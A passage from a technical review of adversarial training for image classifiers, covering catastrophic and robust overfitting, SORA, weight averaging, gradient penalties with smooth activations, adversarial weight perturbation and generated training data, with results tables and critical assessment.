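If the curvature term pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp, and a longer step overshoots. SORA avoids computing H by comparing slopes. Let v = p·g′/‖g‖₁, the slope along p at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. In the quadratic model, the peak is then at

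α* = α / (1 − v)

If the slope halves over the step, v is 0.5 and the peak lies two step lengths from the start. If the slope reverses completely, v is −1 and the peak lies halfway along the step.

For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It starts from uniform random noise within the budget and computes the gradient there.
2. It draws a separate step size for every pixel value, uniformly between 0 and the current α*, and moves each value along the sign of its gradient.
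3. It clips the result to valid pixel values, computes the loss and updates the weights.
4. It updates a moving average of v and uses it to set α* for the next batch.

For stability, SORA replaces the numerator α in the derived formula with a constant, 0.02 (about 5/255), so the formula locates the true peak only if the measured step had that size. SORA also caps α* at twice the budget, or 16/255, so the step starts to shrink only when the average v falls below about 0.68. Because SORA doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget, one pixel value can change by up to 24/255 during training.

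The table shows accuracy in per cent at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. AAER combines N-FGSM with a penalty on adversarial examples that have a lower loss than their starting points.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
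| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

The strongest evidence for SORA comes from PathMNIST, where both random-start methods collapse. On ImageNet-100, SORA beats them by one to three points in robust accuracy and by more in clean accuracy.

In a broader comparison that also covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA matched or beat the robust accuracy of every other one-step method, including GradAlign and Wong's random start. They used a single setting across all datasets for most methods, arguing that extensive tuning would defeat the purpose of fast training. This put GradAlign at a disadvantage, because its penalty strength was fixed at 0.2, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used 0.2 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but 2.5 for SVHN at the same budget. The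 comparison is therefore good evidence that SORA needs little tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned GradAlign.

The evidence for epsilon overfitting as the cause is mixed. On PathMNIST, SORA scored 45.56% under ten-step PGD. It scored 45.35% without the random step size for each pixel value, but 17.23% without the computed α*. Choosing the right step size therefore mattered far more than varying it across pixels. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its cap for nearly the whole run, so adapting it can't have prevented a collapse there. The PathMNIST comparison also relies on a fairly weak attack, since SORA scored about ten points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

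### Pan's account of drifting weights

Curvature and step size both concern the surface over input images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a single-author preprint, asks instead why the weights move to a collapsed state and don't come back. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved two versions of the network every 100 batches. One had the current weights w. The other had a running average w̄, which the program updates after every batch:

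w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

The average thus reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates. Within 100 batches, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Throughout the collapse, the averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%.

The loss of robustness is less abrupt than it appears. In a finer-grained measurement, the agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions declined for 200 to 300 batches before accuracy fell. About 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the typical one did. The network had tended to classify these images correctly by only a narrow margin. After the collapse, a three-step PGD attack measured robust accuracy at 86%, so a short multi-step attack can miss the failure as well.

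Pan then examined the path between the two sets of weights,

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

for 12 pairs saved before and after the collapse, and generated new FGSM examples at every point. Along each path, the training objective stayed within 7.5% of its starting level. Along the paths to collapsed weights, PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions to which the training objective is nearly blind, so training exerts no force that would bring them back.

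That 7.5% may understate the change. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which assigns some of the target probability to wrong classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it can't fall below about 1.5 on ten classes, while uniform guessing gives a loss of only 2.3. A 7.5% change could then cover nearly a fifth of the range between perfect training and uniform guessing.

It is also unclear whether the weights move randomly or in a consistent direction. The preprint argues that a running average of the weights cancels random movement, but concedes that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average too. In earlier results from a public benchmark, the averaged weights avoided collapse in seven of 11 CIFAR-10 runs, but in none of the nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could check.

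### Resetting to the averaged weights

To remedy the collapse, the program measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than eight percentage points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the running average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five.

Pan applied this to a different training method from the one in which the drift was measured. The new method takes one FGSM step from a random start, applies the label loss to the clean image and adds two penalties on the difference between the clean and adversarial logits. One is the squared distance for each image, much as in adversarial logit pairing. The other is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of differences across the whole batch, an idea from an earlier fast method called NuAT.

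The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent at 8/255. The figures for the other methods come from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 | 21.42 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 |
| PGD, multi-step | 44.33 | 21.44 |
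| PGD, multi-step, with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 |

On CIFAR-10, the new method matches the score of multi-step training with weight averaging in about half the time. The resets contribute little to that score, since three of the four training runs never triggered one, and no CIFAR-100 run did. Instead, they protect against collapse. Without them, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5%, while the other two averaged 50.67%. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* had already combined weight averaging with fast training.

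The reset has to happen quickly to work. In one run, a threshold of eight points triggered it in time, and the final accuracy was 50.61%. A threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average had deteriorated too, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, which had no resets, PGD accuracy on the validation images stayed high after robustness on the test set had failed, so checking those validation images would have missed the problem.

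### A penalty that can hide its own failure

Both logit penalties compare the adversarial example with the clean image. Pan warns against comparing it with the attack's random starting point instead, as in

‖z(x + δ₀) − z(x + δ)‖²

where δ₀ is the random start and δ is the finished perturbation. This version is cheaper, because the attack has already computed the logits at the starting point. But the two points differ by the attack's own step, so the penalty rewards the network for being flat in exactly the direction that the attack uses. As the slope in that direction shrinks, the attack's gradient becomes less informative and its examples become weaker. The penalty then falls further, although errors elsewhere within the budget remain.

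The feedback loop is plausible, given how badly logit pairing could mask its gradients, but the preprint's evidence for it is inconsistent. According to the text, this version destroys robustness, but the detailed results list its AutoAttack accuracy as 49.85%, almost the same as the 49.92% for another version that also avoids the extra pass.

The attack's geometry may explain why the choice made so little difference. The random start moves every pixel value up or down by half the budget, and FGSM then takes a full step of ε and clips the total change to ε. If the start and the step agree in sign, the final change is ε. If they disagree, it is ε/2 in the direction of the step. Either way, the finished perturbation has the sign of the attack's gradient at every pixel value, whether measured from the clean image or from the random start. Both penalties therefore flatten the surface in the attack's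 direction, and comparing with the clean image does not reliably prevent masking.

### Curvature, step size or drift?

Curvature and step size are compatible explanations because their effects multiply. In the quadratic model, FGSM overshoots when the step size α times the downward curvature −pᵀHp is larger than the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Shortening the step, as in FGSM training at 7/255, or reducing the curvature, as with GradAlign, can prevent this. SORA measures the ratio directly and adjusts the step.

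The experiment with PGD examples pushed out to ±ε counts against the stronger claim that a *fixed* step causes the collapse. The networks in that experiment trained on images with every pixel value changed by exactly 8/255, and they still became as robust as networks trained with ordinary PGD. A fixed step size seems to be harmful only when the attack chooses its direction from a single gradient.

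Neither factor explains why a network that has trained well for 20 epochs begins to bend its loss surface. It may do so because bending lowers the training loss. Once FGSM starts to overshoot, its examples become easy, and the network can improve on them and on clean images while the loss stays high on the ridge in between. In the four-filter network of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the loss on FGSM examples fell during the collapse as the loss on PGD examples grew tenfold. The seven-point rise in clean accuracy that Pan measured is also consistent with this explanation. It looks like the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when training no longer enforces robustness.

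Pan's finding that the objective barely changes along the path is compatible with a weak but steady push of this kind, and it helps explain why training doesn't recover by itself. It explains less convincingly what starts the collapse. When Pan applied the resets to plain FGSM training, where the drift had been measured, the network reached 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28% for plain FGSM. GradAlign, which acts directly on the bending, reached 47.99% in the same benchmark.

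## Gradient penalties on ImageNet with smooth activation functions

Single-step adversarial training depends on an attack that the network can learn to defeat. A gradient penalty needs no attack, but Finlay and Oberman's version did poorly on ImageNet. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tried a gradient penalty on ImageNet again, with a newer kind of network. They reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on perturbed images, and credit the network's smooth activation functions for the result.

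### The objective and the main result

For each training image, the program minimises

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. The constant σ is there because the network receives pixel values divided by their typical standard deviation, so a change of ε in the image becomes a change of ε/σ in the network's input. Apart from the two weights, this is the first-order estimate of the worst loss under an ℓ∞ attack. Dividing through by 0.8 shows that the penalty counts the estimated damage one and a half times, as if the budget were 6/255. The program computes the weight update by double backpropagation.

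Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the base-sized Swin Transformer, which splits a picture into patches and combines information from neighbouring patches. Its activation function, GELU, looks like a rectified linear unit (ReLU) with the corner rounded off. They started with a network already trained normally on ImageNet, then trained it with the penalty for 100 epochs. The training recipe, which they also used for their own adversarial baseline, came from a 2023 benchmark by Chang Liu and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks were then the most robust on ImageNet.

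The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under AutoAttack at three budgets, with the time per batch on eight graphics cards.

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| PGD training, 3 steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

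At the standard budget of 4/255, the gradient penalty trails adversarial training by 4.5 points in robust accuracy and takes 63% as long per batch. Its clean accuracy is about half a point higher. The adversarial training baseline is strong, since its score of 56.12% almost exactly matches that of Liu and colleagues' public network of the same size.

Counting forward and backward passes separately, the penalty needs five per batch, fewer than the eight for three-step PGD training but more than the four for single-step FGSM training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained the same transformer using FGSM with a random start. Just before it collapsed, at epoch 43, this network was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network under ten-step PGD. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and about 10% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network never collapsed, so the penalty's advantage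 over FGSM training is stability.

A heavier penalty narrows the gap a little. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the network for another 30 epochs with weights of 0.6 on the loss and 1.4 on the gradient. Robust accuracy rose to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about one and a half points, to just over 76%, which left adversarial training ahead on both measures.

### The same penalty with and without a kink

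To test whether the activation function explains the result, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues switched to ResNet-50, which takes less compute to train and normally uses ReLU. They replaced every ReLU in a pretrained network with either GELU or SiLU, another smooth function, equal to x times the sigmoid of x. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the altered networks for three epochs, and trained the ReLU network for three more epochs too. They then trained two copies of each network for 50 epochs, one with the penalty and one with three-step PGD. This time the loss and the penalty each had a weight of 0.5. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

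| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty and by one point under adversarial training. With the penalty on, the ReLU network's clean accuracy was only 17%, which shows that it failed to learn the task, not that misleading gradients were hiding its errors.

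Suppose a ReLU unit contributes a·max(0, wx + b) to the output. Its slope with respect to x is aw when wx + b is positive and zero otherwise, so a squared slope penalty equals (aw)² whenever the unit is on. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove the penalty, but the penalty's derivative with respect to b is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent on the penalty doesn't change b. With GELU, the slope changes gradually as b changes, so the derivative gives a direction in which to move b.

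The opposite problem also arises, because a small update that switches a unit on makes the slope jump. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, give the size of the jump. While the set of active units stays fixed, a ReLU network without bias terms is a product of matrices,

F = W_L Σ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Σ₁ W₁

where each W holds one layer's weights and each Σ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which units are on. Switching off one unit subtracts a matrix of rank one, made from the unit's effect on the logits and the input direction to which it responds. However slight the change in the weights that flips the unit, this matrix is the same size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put the point more abstractly. Gradient descent relies on the objective being nearly linear over a short step, and an objective that contains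 a ReLU network's input gradient need not be.

Adversarial training avoids most of the trouble ReLU causes for gradient penalties because it needs only first derivatives, which are wrong only for units close to the kink. The penalty needs a second derivative, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink.

The explanation is convincing, but the experiment does not prove that gradient penalties can't work for ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman's penalised ReLU network kept 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though under older attacks. Their finite difference may capture some of the ReLU switching that an exact second derivative misses. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave all three ResNets the same penalty weight, so we don't know how the ReLU network would have done with a smaller one.

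Tuning matters even for the smooth networks. The size of the gradient changes drastically at the start of training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that performance collapsed if they used an optimiser that doesn't adapt its step sizes, or too high a learning rate during warm-up. For the transformer, they used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, with half the learning rate of the adversarial training recipe, and raised the penalty to full strength over the first five epochs. They suggest that unsuitable optimisers may be another reason for the earlier disappointing results. Sensitivity to tuning might also explain part of the ReLU network's failure.

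### Smooth adversarial training

The idea that ReLU's kink harms robust training was not new. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, had argued that it weakens adversarial training, and designed a neat test. They trained a ResNet-50 on single-step examples with a budget of 4/255 and always used ReLU to compute the network's output. In some backward passes, however, they substituted the derivative of a smooth approximation called parametric softplus,

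f(x) = (1/α) log(1 + e^(αx)), with α = 10

so that the network itself was unchanged and only the quality of its gradients differed. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, with a 200-step PGD attack.

| Smooth derivative used for | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Finding the perturbation | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Updating the weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Better gradients improved robustness by strengthening the training attack, which slightly reduced clean accuracy, and by making the weight updates more effective, which gave the larger gain without reducing clean accuracy. Using more compute did not make up for ReLU's kink at zero. Adding a second attack step raised the ReLU network's robustness by 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

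Using softplus in the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy. These smooth functions also have nonzero outputs for negative inputs, where ReLU outputs zero, and that difference, rather than smoothness, could have caused the improvement. Xie and colleagues therefore built a smooth function that outputs zero for negative inputs, and it also beat ReLU.

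Their gain of nine points from SiLU is hard to reconcile with the gain of less than two in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNets. The two studies differ in the training attack (one step or three), the optimiser, the data augmentation, the starting weights and the final test, and nobody has varied these one at a time. A weak training attack probably benefits more from cleaner gradients. Later CIFAR-10 results are also evidence against a general rule that smooth activation functions are better. In Yu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18s, GELU barely beat ReLU under AutoAttack, and SiLU, which did best in both ImageNet studies, was 3.3 points worse than ReLU. The benefit of smoothness in adversarial training therefore depends on the setup. There is a stronger mathematical reason to expect a benefit with the gradient penalty, but there has been only one controlled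 comparison.

### Pointing the gradient at edges

Viewed as an image, an ordinary network's input gradient resembles noise, while a robust network's traces the outlines of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this difference by correlating the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the image's edge strength there. The correlation was −0.45 for the normally trained transformer and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained transformers.

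To test whether this pattern is only a by-product of robustness, they trained a transformer with a penalty that rewards alignment between the gradient and the image's edges but ignores the gradient's length. For each image, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network gave higher probability, and computed the gradient of that class's logit. They then maximised the cosine similarity between this gradient and a map of edge strength. After 128 epochs, the network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

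Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that gradients that resemble the image cause robustness. They hope someone could design a network that attends to edges by construction and is robust even after normal training. The 35% is remarkable for a method that uses neither perturbations nor the size of the gradient. But the penalty doesn't constrain that size, so training may have shrunk the gradients while changing their direction. If it did, part of the robustness has a familiar cause, smaller gradients.

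Placing the gradient on the edges is not enough to make a network robust. One variant aligned only the gradient's absolute values with the edges. Training met this objective with a gradient that lay on the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust. A third version, which aligned the gradient of the loss instead of a logit, made no progress in 27 epochs.

### Checks for gradient masking

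A tiny loss gradient can be a sign of gradient masking. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' tests of an ordinary ResNet-50, ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of images. The gradient's ℓ1 norm averaged 0.03 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the images with tiny gradients were vulnerable too.

The penalised transformer holds up much better. Its accuracy was 54% under 100-step PGD and only fell to 51.58% under AutoAttack, which doesn't depend on the penalised loss alone. Doubling the iterations of every gradient-based part of AutoAttack made it succeed on just 0.02% more images, and adding two more attacks gained 0.08%. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, so they were less effective than perturbations made for the penalised network itself. If its gradients were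 misleading, the transferred perturbations should have been more effective. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. These checks make it very unlikely that gradient masking explains the result.

They also ran the penalty on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The penalised ResNet-18 had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, against 69.81% and 42.05% for three-step PGD training. The PGD baseline is weak, since Yu and colleagues' ReLU network of similar size scored nine points higher with a more elaborate form of adversarial training. The 2.5-point gap under AutoAttack is therefore a poor guide to how the penalty compares with the best adversarial training.

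### Why the gap grows with the budget

On ImageNet, the penalised transformer trails adversarial training by 0.4 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The gaps at the two smaller budgets might be wider if the baseline had trained at those budgets instead of at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap keeps growing at larger budgets but stays below ten points up to 32/255. This limit is weaker evidence of comparable robustness than it seems, because both networks' accuracy approaches zero over that range.

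A penalty computed only at the original image should work less well as the attacker moves further from that image, and measurements of the loss geometry support this. The table gives averages over validation images. Normalised curvature is again the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm. The linearity error measures how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points within the budget.

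| Training method | Gradient norm (ℓ2) | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PGD training, 3 steps | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks are almost indistinguishable. The penalty has no curvature term, yet it lowered the Hessian norm about a millionfold. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each image towards its attacked version, the penalised network's curvature rose well above that of the adversarially trained one, and its gradient and loss rose too. They suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the clean images.

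Applying the penalty at points other than the clean image helped only slightly. Ten more epochs with the penalty measured at images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Starting from the adversarially trained network and applying the penalty at attacked images for one epoch gave 56.49%, just above adversarial training alone, but this requires the attack that the penalty was meant to replace.

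### Pretrained weights and later work

Every ImageNet run with the penalty started from a network that already classified ordinary images well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this to save compute, since training from scratch would have taken about three weeks instead of one. They argue from Liu and colleagues' results that pretraining changes the exact figures but not the overall conclusions. But those results concern adversarial training, and a penalty that is unstable early in training might depend much more on a good starting point. Jakubovitz and Giryes had found, on small networks, that their penalty worked better when they added it after normal training. It is unknown whether the ImageNet result would hold for a network trained from random initialization.

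No independent replication of the ImageNet result appears to have been published by October 2026. Later work has tested related penalties on a smaller scale. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the largest gradient norm among the logits and reports better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Martnishn's sweep combined an input gradient penalty with both ReLU and GELU, but included no adversarial attacks. The penalty was the best of six options in only one of 32 pairings of activation function and dataset, and that pairing used neither ReLU nor GELU.

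Johnson and Rim avoid the second derivative in ReLU networks. For a given input, applying ReLU to a layer's signals z has the same effect as multiplying them by I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a unit vector obtained from the forward pass. Tracing each layer's v back through the weights gives one direction in input space per hidden layer, and training penalises the network's response along those directions. On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28% to 9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25%.

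Johnson and Rim's training takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps and matches three-step PGD training for changes of up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm. PGD training does better against larger changes. The 2% range is narrow, since fooling Jakubovitz and Giryes's undefended MNIST network took changes of about 21% on average. Johnson and Rim don't claim that their method also works on larger images.

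## How far more data and larger models have taken adversarial training

Gradient penalties have come within a few points of adversarial training on ImageNet, but adversarial training has improved since Mądry and colleagues proposed it in 2017. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their network had 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a network from 2023 had 71%. Most of that gain came from making robustness carry over from training images to new ones, by stopping training at the right time, adding data and enlarging the network. Little of it came from new ways to flatten the loss around each image.

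### Robust overfitting

An ordinary image network usually keeps improving on new images as training continues, even after it classifies every training image correctly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on new images peaks and then falls. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end. The loss on the perturbed training images kept falling throughout. The table gives robust accuracy on test images, converted from their error rates.

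| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best during training (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The decline is gradual, unlike catastrophic overfitting, and it affects networks trained on multi-step attacks. It leaves them much more robust on training images than on test images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and found that it withstood PGD on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. They note that with ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images is always below ten points.

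The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the best-scoring version of the network. For a ResNet-18, that version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing the version by its test accuracy, which gives an unfair advantage, would have yielded 53.3%.

Early stopping also changes how newer methods compare with PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and finished at 49.4%, so the published 56.6% depended on stopping early. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7%. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone can match virtually all the improvements over PGD training reported for recent methods.

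They also tried standard ways to reduce overfitting: two penalties on large weights, cutout (which masks part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). At the end of training, these gave robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, all worse than early stopping. Changing the learning rate more smoothly didn't prevent the decline either. Wider networks were more robust at both the peak and the end of training, but a large gap remained.

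Rice and colleagues found that only extra data clearly beat early stopping. They used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 more small photographs, and training on these as well raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%. But accuracy still varied so much from epoch to epoch that its average at the end of training was no better than what early stopping achieved without the extra images.

### Flattening the loss over the weights

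Wu and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in a different surface, the loss as a function of the network's weights. Let ρ(w) be the average loss on PGD examples for a network with weights w. They moved the weights by varying amounts in a random direction and plotted how ρ changed, generating new PGD examples for the altered network at each point. Earlier researchers had reused the original network's examples, which underestimates the loss because those examples are not the worst ones for the altered weights.

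In their CIFAR-10 run, the surface stayed flat until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103 and then grew sharper as the gap widened. Training methods with smaller gaps also had flatter surfaces. This is a correlation, so they tested it by flattening the surface deliberately. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) solves

min_w max_v ρ(w + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

where v is a change to the weights and γ is typically 0.005. The limit is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights means little. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged.

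For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It finds an adversarial version of every image with ten PGD steps.
2. It takes one gradient step on the weights that raises the average loss on those images, within the limit for each layer.
3. It computes the weight gradient at the altered weights, uses it for the update, and then removes the alteration.

Each image gets its own input perturbation, while the whole batch shares one weight perturbation. The extra step adds about 8% to training time. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at 8/255. The method that uses unlabelled photographs is robust self-training, which Yair Carmon and colleagues proposed in 2019.

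| Training method | Clean | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| Pre-training on other images | 87.89 | 88.33 | 54.92 | 57.39 |
| Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 |

The gains are modest, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) helps least when the network already trains on the extra images, as one would expect if AWP and extra data address the same problem. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly finds that AWP's gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. On a ResNet-18, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%, a much larger gain than in peak robust accuracy.

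A flat loss over the weights helps the robustness learned in training carry over to new images, but the network still has to learn that robustness from perturbed inputs. With γ = 0.02, Wu and colleagues got their flattest surface and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but robust accuracy fell on both sets of images. Early stopping also gave a very flat surface but not the highest test robustness, because the network had reached only 60% on the training images.

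Wu and colleagues justify AWP with a bound on a network's average robust error when random noise is added to its weights. The bound includes the average rise in loss from this noise, and AWP reduces the worst-case rise, which is at least as large. This is a weak explanation of why AWP works, because in their experiments random noise barely raised the loss until it was about as large as the weights themselves. At the sizes AWP uses, there was little average rise to remove.

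In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) start from a related bound that allows the weights to be correlated. They add a penalty on those correlations, which they estimate from the signals inside the network. They report that this improves robustness, both alone and combined with existing forms of adversarial training.

### Boundary thickness

The same gap between training and test images shows up in a measurement of the network's outputs. Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), measure how far an input has to travel while the network moves from fairly confident to undecided. They take a training image x_r that the network assigns to class i, and an adversarial version x_s that it assigns to class j. Let g be the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. The boundary thickness is the average, over many such pairs, of

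‖x_r − x_s‖₂ × (share of the straight line from x_r to x_s on which α < g < β)

with α = 0 and β = 0.75 in most of their experiments. A thick boundary is one that the network's probabilities cross slowly.

Researchers trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, varying the initial learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, the strength of cutout, and the stopping time one at a time. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy. In separate runs without adversarial training, the boundary became thinner each time the learning rate dropped. Such drops also trigger robust overfitting in adversarial training.

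Like a loss gradient, though, thickness can mislead because it depends on the scale of the logits. For a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w, thickness equals 1.95/‖w‖ with these values of α and β, so scaling up the weights thins the boundary without moving it. Thickness therefore partly measures confidence, which usually grows when a network overfits.

Yang, Khanna and colleagues also report that thickness distinguishes their networks where the margin, or distance to the boundary, does not. But they could only estimate the margin, by following the direction of an attack. Exact distances for the test images would, by definition, reflect robust accuracy. Their comparison supports using thickness as a diagnostic that takes little compute, but it does not show that thickness matters more than distance.

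### Generated training images

If the main problem is that robustness doesn't carry over well to new images, more training images should help, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) added images from generative models, which learn to produce new images resembling their training data. Adversarial training then performed well beyond the best previous results, which they attribute to the diversity of the generated images and how well these complement the real ones.

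In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated training images with a newer, better diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps to produce a picture. Their best network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.58 points above the previous record. It also trained on 50 million generated images, a thousand times the number in CIFAR-10's training set.

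The table follows the CIFAR-10 test at 8/255 through these changes. The networks differ in size as well as in training data.

| Training | Extra images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples, original recipe | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| PGD examples, early stopping | None | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| TRADES with AWP | None | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| Robust self-training with AWP | Unlabelled photographs | 88.25 | 60.05 |
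| Diffusion images, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Extra data raised both clean and robust accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that much of the trade-off between them comes from poor generalisation. The table doesn't separate the effects of data and model size, because the networks also grew. The robust self-training network was a WideResNet-28-10, while the 2023 network was a WideResNet-70-16, which is 2.5 times as deep and 1.6 times as wide.

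*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model for more than generating images. It reports that the model's internal representations of images are already partly robust, and that training a classifier to align its own representations with them consistently improved adversarial training across datasets and settings.

### The leaderboard and the limits of scale

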